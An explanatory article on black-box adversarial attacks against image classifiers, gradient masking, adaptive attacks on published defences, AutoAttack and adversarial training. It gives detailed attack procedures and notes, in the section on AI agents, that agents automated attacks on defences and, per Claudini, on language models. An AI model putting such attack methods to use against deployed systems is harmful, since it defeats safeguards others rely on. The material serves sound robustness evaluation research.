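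### Saving queries with prior knowledge

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step. Bandit attacks, introduced in 2018, exploit two ways in which the gradient is predictable. The gradient changes little from one small step to the next, so the attacker can keep a running estimate and correct it with a couple of queries per step. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate the gradient on a coarser grid and enlarge the estimate to the size of the image.

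Zheng and colleagues use a 20 by 20 grid for CIFAR-10, which leaves 1,200 numbers to estimate instead of 3,072. If the coarse grid lost no information, 50 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.20 instead of 0.13. The reduction in numbers to estimate is much larger for big photographs, where the same grid replaces more than 150,000 values.

SignHunter, from 2020, estimates only the sign of each slope, not its size. It flips all the signs in a region of the image together, keeps the flip if the scores improve, and moves on to smaller regions. A single query can set the signs for hundreds of values, though some will be wrong until a later flip of a smaller region corrects them.

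A surrogate model is another source of prior knowledge. Suppose its gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the target's. An attacker would need about 128 random pairs, or 256 queries, to reach the same alignment from scratch, whereas the surrogate supplies it for nothing at every step. Surrogate-guided attacks use this in different ways:

- PRGF (prior-guided random gradient-free) steers its random directions towards the surrogate's gradient, then uses the target's scores to refine the estimate.
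- BASES attacks a weighted group of surrogates and uses the target's answers only to adjust the weights. With 20 surrogates, the attacker searches over 20 numbers instead of 3,072.
- MCG (meta conditional generator) trains a network to propose perturbations, adapts it to the image under attack, and hands the result to an ordinary query attack. It also retrains the surrogate on the target's answers as they come in.

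Zheng and colleagues found that attacks of this kind reached high success rates with the fewest queries. *TransferBench*, a 2025 comparison of attacks built on several surrogates, seems to contradict this. Across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including robust targets, it found that refining such attacks with queries helped little or not at all.

The two comparisons use different baselines. Zheng and colleagues compare surrogate-guided attacks with query attacks that have no surrogate, while *TransferBench* compares them with transfer attacks that don't use queries to refine the attack. Both results would follow if surrogate-guided attacks owed most of their success to the surrogate. In that case, a low query count mainly reflects a good surrogate, and the count should rise when the target's defence makes the surrogate a poor match.

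### One iteration of Square Attack

Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help, without using a surrogate or an estimated gradient. As in FGSM, every colour value moves up or down by the full 8 steps allowed, except where it is cut off at 0 or 255.

The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in randomly chosen colours. Suppose the margin for a cat image is now 0.68. One iteration then goes as follows:

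1. Choose the size of a square. Zheng and colleagues start with 5% of the image's area. On a 32 by 32 image that is 51.2 pixels, and √51.2 is about 7.2, so the side is 7 pixels.
2. Choose a random position for the square, of which there are 26 × 26 = 676, and a random direction for each of the three colours, say red down and green and blue up.
3. Inside the square, set each value to the original plus or minus 8. This replaces any earlier change there. A red value that was 120 in the original and 128 after the stripes is now 112.
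4. Query the target with the new image and compute the margin.
5. If the margin has fallen, for example to 0.61, keep the square. If it has stayed the same or risen, discard the square and return to the previous image.

The attack stops when the margin becomes negative or the query budget runs out. Each iteration uses one query whether or not the square is kept, so 10,000 queries allow about 10,000 attempts. The square covers 49 pixels, or 147 of the image's 3,072 values.

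The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves after 10, 50 and 200 iterations and several more times after that, so the side goes from 7 pixels to 5, 4 and 3. Large squares make quick progress at first, when much of the random pattern is wrong. Later, a large square would overwrite too many useful changes, so a small one is more likely to improve the image.

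Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, gets 5,000 queries per image. On Mądry and colleagues' 2017 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its success rate was about 39%, compared with about 50% for all four parts of AutoAttack together. An attacker who saw only this network's scores could therefore achieve most of the white-box success rate.

### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a small change to a correctly classified image has helped. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise or a photograph of something else, and move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The perturbation starts very large and shrinks as the attack proceeds. The attack succeeds when the perturbation fits within the budget.

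**Boundary Attack**, the earliest of the three described here, does this by trial and error. At each step it moves a little in a random direction, staying roughly the same distance from the original image, then moves a little towards the original. It keeps the result if the label is still wrong and otherwise tries again. Zheng and colleagues start both moves at a relative size of 0.01 and let the attack adapt them. If every step shortened the distance by 1%, reducing it to a twentieth would take about 300 accepted steps. Rejected steps come on top of that, and they become common near the boundary, where a random move easily restores the correct label.

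**HopSkipJump**, from 2020, estimates a direction from the labels instead of guessing one. It repeats four operations:

1. Search for the boundary. The attacker queries the midpoint between the original image and the misclassified one, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the crossing point to about a thousandth of the starting distance.
2. Estimate the way out. From the crossing point, the attacker tries many tiny random changes uᵢ and records φᵢ = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average of φᵢ·uᵢ points approximately at right angles to the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
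3. Take a step in that direction. If the resulting image has the correct label again, halve the step until it has a wrong one.
4. Return to the first operation with the new image. Because it lies further inside the wrong region, the search towards the original can now end closer to it.

At the boundary, labels are nearly as informative as scores. If the boundary is locally flat, 100 labels give a direction with a cosine of about 0.14 to the ideal one, while NES, which uses scores, reaches 0.13 with the same number of queries (50 pairs). Label-only attacks need more queries largely because they start far from the original image and have to find the boundary again after every step.

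HopSkipJump usually starts with 100 direction queries and increases that number in proportion to the square root of the round number, because it needs better estimates as it gets closer. If the searches take about 15 more queries per round, 10,000 queries are enough for about 27 rounds. Three later attacks, QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA, keep this framework but draw their random changes from a smaller set, such as smooth patterns, much as bandit attacks use a coarse grid.

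**RayS**, also from 2020, targets the ℓ∞ budget directly and does not estimate a gradient. It considers only directions d whose entries are all +1 or −1, so every colour value moves up or down by the same amount. For a given d, let r be the smallest amount for which x + r·d gets a wrong label. RayS searches for the d with the smallest r and succeeds once r is at most 8 steps.

Suppose the best direction so far needs r = 20. RayS flips the direction's signs in a large block of the image and makes one query at r = 20. If the label is correct, RayS treats the new direction as no better and drops it. If the label is wrong, the new direction may need less than 20, and RayS uses about five more queries to find the new r to within one step. Most failed attempts take a single query, while HopSkipJump uses a hundred or more before it moves. The blocks start large and become smaller, as in SignHunter.

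### How to read a curve of success against queries

The most informative way to report a query attack is a curve with the number of queries, Q, on the horizontal axis and the attack success rate after at most Q queries on the vertical axis. The curve never falls because the success rate is cumulative.

The left end of the curve shows how well the attack works with few queries, when a good surrogate helps most. The right end shows how many images it can break within the query limit. If the curve is still climbing at 10,000 queries, allowing more would lower the measured robust accuracy. If it is flat, this attack has stopped making progress, though another attack might still break more images. When the curves of two attacks cross, the better attack depends on how many queries are allowed.

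Many papers replace the curve with a success rate and an average number of queries. Zheng and colleagues compute both the mean and the median over successful attacks only, which can make a stronger attack look worse. Suppose attack A fools half the images at a mean of 200 queries, and attack B matches it on those images but also fools another 40% of the full set at a mean of 4,000 queries. B's mean over its successful attacks is then about 1,900 queries, compared with 200 for A, even though B fools more images.

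| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate within 10,000 queries | 50% | 90% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 200 | 1,889 |
| Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,700 |

B is at least as good as A on every image, yet its mean query count over successes is more than nine times as high. Counting each failure as the full query budget correctly ranks B ahead of A. Zheng and colleagues sometimes divide the mean by the success rate to measure how hard a network is to attack, but this still makes B look worse, with about 2,100 for B and 400 for A.

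The median over successes also needs care, because it describes a different point on each curve. For A it is the number of queries at which the curve reaches 25%, and for B the number at which it reaches 45%. The mean is sensitive to a few images that need many queries. Zheng and colleagues found large differences between images even within a class. Every attack failed on some images, and others required very many queries. Their plots suggest that these images lie far from the boundary with any other class.

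### What the attacks cost in BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* runs its attacks in one code base, with the same limits on queries and perturbations. The final version includes 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks from 2017 to 2023. The query attacks run in targeted and untargeted form under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. Untargeted attacks get 10,000 queries per image and targeted ones get 100,000, because most targeted attacks would not fool the network even once with 10,000. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.03 (7.65/255), slightly below the usual 8/255.

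Zheng and colleagues attack all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on six networks. Four are ordinary networks (a ResNet-50, a VGG-19, an Inception v3 and a DenseNet-121) with clean accuracies between 93.65% and 94.06%. The other two are adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10s. Zheng and colleagues list their clean accuracies as 60.75% and 62.80%, but these are probably robust accuracies entered by mistake. Another adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 in the same list has a clean accuracy of 89.69%.

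The CIFAR-10 success rates and query counts are on the project's online leaderboard. The published analysis focuses on ImageNet, mostly with a ResNet-50 target, so its rankings are only indirect evidence about CIFAR-10.

Nearly all score-based attacks reached a high success rate in the untargeted test, and they differed mainly in how many queries they needed. Success rates rose fastest for the surrogate-guided attacks MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack. Square Attack was the fastest of the random-search methods. Among the attacks that estimate gradients or their signs, SignHunter reached its maximum success rate with few queries. AdvFlow, a relative of NES, also ended with a high success rate, but it used many queries on each image, a weakness that a table of final success rates would not show. Its success rate stayed low for a long time before rising steeply.

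The perturbation budget had a large effect on success rates. At 1/255, no score-based attack fooled the network on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, NES fooled it on 79% and all the others on 100%. Results at 10,000 queries can therefore differ widely because of the perturbation budget.

Label-only attacks varied more. Early ones, such as Boundary Attack and OPT, had low success rates and used many queries. CISA, which starts from an example built with a surrogate model and refines it with queries, reduced the perturbation most sharply in the first queries. RayS and Sign Flip Attack, another random search, also reduced it quickly, while OPT and its successor Sign-OPT still had large perturbations after many queries.

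These label-only curves show the mean squared size of the perturbation, although the attacks ran under an ℓ∞ budget. This measure disadvantages RayS, which changes every value by the same amount and so has the largest possible mean square for a given ℓ∞ size. The overall ranking is also uncertain, because Zheng and colleagues judge gradient-estimating attacks better than random search under the ℓ∞ budget but also report that random search needed fewer queries in the untargeted ℓ∞ test.

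The results also compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks under targeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, with up to 100,000 queries. Adversarial training greatly reduced the success rate but left the number of queries per success about the same, so query counts alone would not show its benefit. It appears to prevent attacks on many images from succeeding within the query limit, while attacks on the remaining vulnerable images still need few queries. Defences that add noise to the queries affected the number of queries more than the final success rate.

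MCG's success rate was only 10% to 15% lower against defended networks than against the undefended one. Sign Flip Attack and RayS stayed above 70% against every defence tested, whereas QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA reached around 40%, and OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. These high rates do not carry over to the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. One of the two adversarially trained ImageNet networks had been trained to resist changes of only 1/255, less than a seventh of the attack's budget.

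Image size is another reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues resized ImageNet images to between 32 and 400 pixels per side and found that attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget succeeded less often on the small ones. This fits the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the combined effect of many tiny changes grows with the number of colour values. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. But estimating a gradient takes fewer queries when there are fewer values, so attacks on small images could need more queries or fewer overall.

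### Query attacks since BlackboxBench

Newer attacks do not always keep their advantage on small images. DACES, a label-only attack introduced in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (2026), builds on evolutionary search, which keeps adjusting the distribution it draws random changes from. On ImageNet, DACES took an average of 25.0 seconds, while CGBA, another label-only attack, took 75.2. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, DACES took 23.6 seconds and CGBA took 23.8. On an ordinary processor, DACES took 4,332 seconds and HopSkipJump took 4,743. These times include the attacker's own computation, so they do not show how many queries each attack used.

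BruSLeAttack, a score-based attack from 2024, uses the results of earlier queries to choose which pixels to replace. It limits how many pixels may change, whereas Square Attack at 8/255 limits how far each pixel value may move, so their query counts cannot be compared.

In *BlackboxBench*, the strongest score-based attack (MCG) and the strongest label-based attack (CISA) both use a surrogate model as well as queries. Testing with only Square Attack or RayS can therefore underestimate an attacker who has a well-matched surrogate, especially when the attacker can make only a few hundred queries.

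## Why can a defence score well and still be weak?

Measured robust accuracy is too high whenever the attack misses adversarial examples that exist. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the resulting gap the model's obscurity to that attack. In terms of accuracy:

obscurity = measured robust accuracy − true robust accuracy

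A defence can score well because the attack used to test it was too weak, so the score overestimates the model's robustness. Nobody can compute the overestimate exactly, but a stronger attack gives a minimum. If one attack leaves 75% of images correctly classified and a better one leaves 10%, the first score was at least 65 percentage points too high.

Gradient masking is a common reason that a weak defence scores well. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient no longer points towards them, so FGSM and PGD move the input in the wrong direction or not at all.

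### Three ways to spoil a gradient

The usual names for the three forms (shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients) come from a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

Shattered gradients come from operations whose output jumps. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Red values of 117, 118 and 119 all become 112, so the slope at 117 is zero. An attacker with a budget of 8 steps can raise 117 to 121, which rounds to 128, but the gradient at 117 doesn't show that this would change the rounded value.

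JPEG compression includes this kind of rounding. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, it raised accuracy from 0% to 15% against PGD examples built on the same classifier without the compression. Uesato and colleagues then attacked the compression and classifier together with SPSA, the query attack that estimates slopes from score differences, and accuracy fell back to 0%.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence uses randomness. For example, a defence that placed second in a 2017 competition resized and padded each image by random amounts, so a gradient computed for one random draw could be a poor guide to the next. Its designers had attacked it using a fixed set of 21 resizing patterns. In the replication by Uesato and colleagues, this attack left 36% accuracy on ImageNet. An attack that drew a new pattern at every step, and so followed the average gradient, reduced accuracy to 1%. This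 averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Vanishing gradients come from long chains of computation, because the gradient of a chain is the product of the gradients of its steps. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains at the end. Extreme confidence also shrinks the gradient, even in a short chain.

### PixelDefend on CIFAR-10

PixelDefend, which Yang Song and colleagues proposed in 2017, is an early example of purification, a defence in which a generative model trained to imitate ordinary images cleans the input before a standard classifier labels it. PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable an image is, one pixel at a time. It searches for a more probable image within 16/255 of the input and passes that image to the classifier. The reasoning is that adversarial images are improbable, so moving towards more probable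 images should undo the attack.

Song and colleagues had considered two kinds of attack. A gradient attack through the whole process was impractical because the gradient vanished over the many steps of the search. Transfer attacks from the undefended classifier worked poorly. When Uesato and colleagues repeated the transfer test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the strongest attack, FGSM, left 75% accuracy. They then ran SPSA on the purifier and classifier together. SPSA needs only the final scores, so vanishing gradients did not affect it, and accuracy fell to 10% or less.

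The exact figure could differ for the original PixelDefend, because Uesato and colleagues used a faster version of the search. It could also be too high, because a longer attack might break more images. Running the attack for longer takes a lot of computation, since every SPSA query runs the whole purification.

A defence can appear robust without disrupting the attacker's gradients. Uesato and colleagues also used the PixelCNN as a detector that rejects improbable images. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples while rejecting 1% of unaltered images. When they changed PGD to maximise the image's probability as well as the classifier's error, the detector caught none of the examples at the same threshold.

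For comparison, an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. SPSA is therefore not a stronger attack in general. It did much better than earlier attacks on PixelDefend because those attacks had no useful gradient.

### When a black-box attack wins, and when it doesn't

An attacker who has the model's weights can also run every black-box attack. If a white-box attack fools the model on fewer images than a black-box attack does, it must be missing adversarial examples, so the model's accuracy under that white-box attack is little evidence of robustness.

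Croce and Hein's measurements of several networks show how this check works. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 8/255 for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues and for three later defences, by Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2020), Aamir Mustafa and colleagues (2019) and Alvin Chan and colleagues (2020). The PGD column gives accuracy under a white-box attack that uses the ordinary loss.

| Network | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | All of AutoAttack |
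|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Mustafa | 89.16 | 8.16 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

On Pang's network, Square Attack did far more damage than PGD. A tester could tell from those two results alone that the 89.48% was meaningless. Mustafa's and Chan's networks pass the same check, because PGD did more damage than Square Attack on both, yet almost none of their robustness is real.

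Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) relied on this check in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. They added a term to the training loss that pulls the internal features of each class towards a separate centre and pushes the classes apart. They reasoned that if the regions for "cat" and "dog" are far enough apart, no small change to an image can move it from one to the other. When they also used adversarial training, their network had 91.89% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 46.7% under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.03, and 88.8% under PGD examples transferred from an undefended VGG-19.

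They gave three reasons to think the network did not mask gradients. Multi-step attacks beat the one-step FGSM, larger budgets lowered accuracy, and white-box attacks did more damage than transfer attacks. All three observations were true, but a year later AutoAttack reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 0.28%. That test apparently used another version of the network, since Croce and Hein list its originally reported robust accuracy as 32.32%. The gap between 0.28% and either reported figure is far too large for a difference in version to explain.

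Comparing a white-box attack with a transfer attack can't show that both are weak. The white-box PGD of Mustafa and colleagues took only ten steps of fixed size. Croce and Hein's version, with 100 steps and the same loss, reduced accuracy to 8.16%. The transfer attack was weak because an undefended surrogate is a poor match for an adversarially trained target. When Mustafa and colleagues used the network of Mądry and colleagues as the surrogate, accuracy under transfer fell from 88.8% to 71.72%.

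The winner of the 2017 competition, which had withstood more than 100 black-box attackers, is an even starker example. It used a neural network to denoise each image before classification. Its designers' "white-box" test generated attacks on the classifier without the denoiser, then transferred them to the full defence. When Uesato and colleagues replicated this test on ImageNet, the defence kept 75% accuracy. But the denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients, and plain PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%.

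### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack's four attacks tend to fail for different reasons, and their fixed settings keep a tester from weakening them by a bad choice.

1. APGD-CE is PGD with the ordinary loss (cross-entropy) and an automatic step size. The steps start at twice the budget. At set checkpoints the attack halves them and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled.
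2. APGD-DLR uses the same steps with a different loss and aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that turns the image into each wrong class, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack makes random changes guided by the scores alone.

The different loss in APGD-DLR deals with overconfident networks. A network turns its logits z into probabilities p, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

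∇L = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss. With cross-entropy loss, that gradient is zero when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Suppose the three highest logits for a cat image are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "deer", which gives "cat" a probability of about 87%. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no prediction, so the model is no more robust. But the computer now rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1 and the others to 0, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow.

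The difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes the scale:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

In the example, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive once the classifier gives a wrong label. The targeted version has a slightly different denominator. One network from 2019 had 81.30% clean accuracy, 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE and 41.16% under APGD-DLR.

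The three white-box attacks in the set all need a usable gradient. Square Attack needs no gradient, so it covers the cases where they fail for lack of one. Croce and Hein tested 28 non-random CIFAR-10 networks under an ℓ∞ budget, and Square Attack was the strongest attack in the set on only one of them, the k-winners-take-all network. On handwritten digits, it was strongest or tied for strongest on all nine networks. A gradient-free attack is therefore a safeguard alongside the other three, but on CIFAR-10 it is a poor substitute for them.

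Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and papers such as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still use it that way. But AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, without tailoring them to how each one works.

### Thirteen defences that fell to adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed to exploit the weak point of a specific defence. By 2020 nearly every new defence was published with a test of this kind, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined whether these tests were adequate, using thirteen defences from three leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas. Its attacks lowered the accuracy of all thirteen well below what their designers had claimed, and most of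 the defences added no robustness over a baseline model.

No new technique was necessary, because EOT already handled randomness and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handled steps without a usable gradient. BPDA runs the image forward through the real defence but substitutes a smooth function when computing the gradient. In the rounding example, the attacker would round on the forward pass and compute the gradient as if rounding did nothing. This often works for denoising steps too, because their output is close to their input.

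The designers usually tested their defences with attacks more complicated than the ones that succeeded. Many reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without checking whether it suited the new one. Some ran attacks that ignored part of the defence. Others maximised a loss that did not track the attack's success, so even finding its maximum might not have made the classifier err.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that combining a defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the attack used during training can't find the adversarial examples, the network does not learn to resist them.

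The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the class scores change abruptly. Its designers masked the gradient to protect against gradient attacks. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying score-based or label-only attacks on functions this hard to differentiate, even when the weights are available.

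In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still described progress on small perturbations as slow and often held back by evaluations that lacked rigour.

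### What AI agents have automated

The claim about automation was reasonable in 2020, when automation meant a fixed program such as AutoAttack. An AI agent can read a defence's code, write an attack for it, then run and revise that attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents do this. They started from more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code, and got 46 of those running, in 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

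The agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. General-purpose coding agents broke none, so Carlini and colleagues built one that works through four stages. The counts are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the March 2025 version:

| Stage | Defences that passed, out of 51 |
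|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the whole defence differentiable | 22 |
| Get FGSM to work | 13 |
| Get PGD to work | 11 |

The agent often got stuck on the same things that had misled human testers. Some defences had steps with no obvious smooth substitute. In one case the agent invented a gradient that was the sum of the pixels, which let the code run but gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right repair. Other failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked.

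The scores rose quickly. In the final version, published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that their best group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the defences and 79% of the exercises.

The remaining 63% are not all failures of the agents, since some of those defences may be robust enough to count as unbroken. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues would do so even under the full AutoAttack, which leaves it at 44.04% accuracy, just above half its clean accuracy. Published attacks on the same defences may also have contributed to some of the agents' successes, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably help in the March tests.

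Agents have automated adaptive attacks for more than a third of a varied set of real defences, using models that newer ones have since far surpassed. The claim that such attacks cannot be automated is therefore no longer literally true, but attacks still have to be tailored to each defence, since the agents succeed by tailoring theirs to its code. The same approach works outside image classification. *Claudini* (2026) used agents to devise attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes such searches as the minimum test for any defence.

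### Purification under attacks that ignore it

Newer purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure (2022) adds some noise to the incoming image, which masks part of the perturbation, and then removes the noise step by step. This puts randomness and a long chain of computation in front of the classifier, so a carelessly designed gradient attack can easily fail.

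Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the others. Adversarial changes make its reconstructions much worse. The purifier therefore adjusts the image in small gradient steps until the reconstruction error falls, and then hands it to the classifier. The best version uses a diffusion model for the reconstruction and fine-tunes it with the classifier's loss. Its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, mostly on samples of 512 test images, depend enormously on the attack:

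| Attack | What it works from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.11 |
| Square Attack | Scores, with no knowledge of the defence | 93.27 |
| RayS | Labels, with no knowledge of the defence | 93.03 |
| BPDA with EOT | Approximate gradients | 85.41 |
| AutoAttack | Full gradients | 75.83 |
| PGD with EOT | Exact gradients, 200 steps, 20 random draws per step | 62.13 |

The two query attacks had no effect on the defended network, although they reduced the accuracy of an undefended network of the same design to 19.15% and 1.23%. The result was similar for DiffPure, which had 89.15% accuracy both without an attack and under Square Attack, and 90.51% under RayS. The RayS figure is higher than the accuracy without an attack, which suggests that RayS had no effect and the difference is due to chance.

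Dou and colleagues describe this attacker as having no knowledge of the defence, which fits two set-ups. The attack may have run on the bare classifier, with the finished images then passed through the purifier, which would make it a transfer test with an undefended surrogate. Or the queries may have gone through the purifier, whose randomness makes the answers vary. Square Attack would then keep squares that seemed to help only by chance, and RayS would treat one accidental wrong label as proof that a direction works. An attacker who knew about the randomness could average several answers to each query.

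In either case, the results show only that a standard query attack will probably fail if it doesn't account for purification. A black-box attack that does account for it might still succeed. PGD with exact gradients found adversarial examples within the same budget for about 31 of every 100 test images, so a lack of them can't explain why the standard attack fails. With 512 images, the sampling margin on the 62.13% is about 4 points, which is far too small to change these conclusions.

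The white-box results span 23 points, and much of that spread is probably due to how well the attacker computes and averages the gradient. Dou and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based defences because it doesn't get proper gradients through the diffusion steps. Those studies recompute intermediate results during the backward pass, which makes the complete gradient practical to compute. DiffPure's accuracy was 78.53% under BPDA and 42.20% under PGD with exact gradients, though the second figure is for a larger classifier.

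In the paper's comparison with adversarial training, the best version of the defence scored 75.83% under AutoAttack, about 12 points above the best adversarially trained network, which scored 63.35%. The stronger attack lowers the defence's score to 62.13%, which eliminates that lead.

PGD with exact gradients isn't always the strongest attack either. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 60.80%, compared with 63.90% under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack was slightly stronger against the two versions of AMRM-Pure without a diffusion model. A tester therefore has to try both. Even then, 62.13% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

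Chance also affects how testers count successes. Suppose the defence classifies an adversarial image correctly four times out of five. A tester who runs it once will usually count the image as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one error. Taking a majority vote over several purification runs would reduce this weakness, but the purifier would have to run several times for every image.

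## What does adversarial training cost in clean accuracy, and what does it buy?

Adversarial training has held up far better than the defences that adaptive attacks broke, but it lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network classified about 87% of unaltered images correctly, while ordinary networks reach 95% or more. Researchers have since argued over whether that loss is avoidable.

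### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average over the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training approximates it with PGD:

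1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD on them against the current weights, typically ten steps of 2/255.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The altered images go out of date as the weights change, so the attack has to run again for every batch. With a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

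### TRADES and its weight

An attacked image can come out wrong because the network got it wrong already, or because the network got it right but a class boundary lay within the budget. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues used this to split the error in two:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

For the 2017 network, the 55.96% error under AutoAttack consists of 12.86% clean error and 43.10% boundary error. Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind its own term in the loss:

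L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards predicting the correct label on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the output under attack and does not use the correct label.

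The weight β sets the exchange rate between the two. Suppose training could leave a network in either of two states on a cat image, with "dog" as the only other label:

| | "Cat", unaltered | "Cat", attacked | First term | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident state | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| Cautious state | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

With β = 0.1, the confident state has the lower total loss (0.12 against 0.23), even though the attack succeeds. With β = 1, the cautious state has a much lower total loss (0.28 against 1.15), and the attack fails. In the cautious state, the network still labels this cat correctly, but on a harder image the same caution can change the label to "dog", which lowers clean accuracy.

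Zhang and colleagues found that raising β from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%. Accuracy under attack cannot keep rising with β, because when β is enormous, the model gets the lowest loss by giving every image the same probabilities. No attack can change that output, but it is correct for only one image in ten.

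### Is the trade-off inherent?

The best-known argument that robustness can require lower clean accuracy is a 2018 construction by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

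With p = 0.9, η = 0.1 and 900 weak features, a single weak feature gives the right label only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean of 0.1 is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can shift the mean of each weak feature from +0.1 to −0.1, and the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

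No cleverer combination of features escapes this. In ordinary data the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in 10% of examples, and then the weak ones are right. Under attack they contradict each other in 90% of examples, and then the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot tell an attacked example from an ordinary one, so for each percentage point of clean accuracy that it gives up by trusting the strong feature, it gains nine points under attack. Robust accuracy is therefore at most nine times the clean error:

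| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 9% |
| 95% | 45% |
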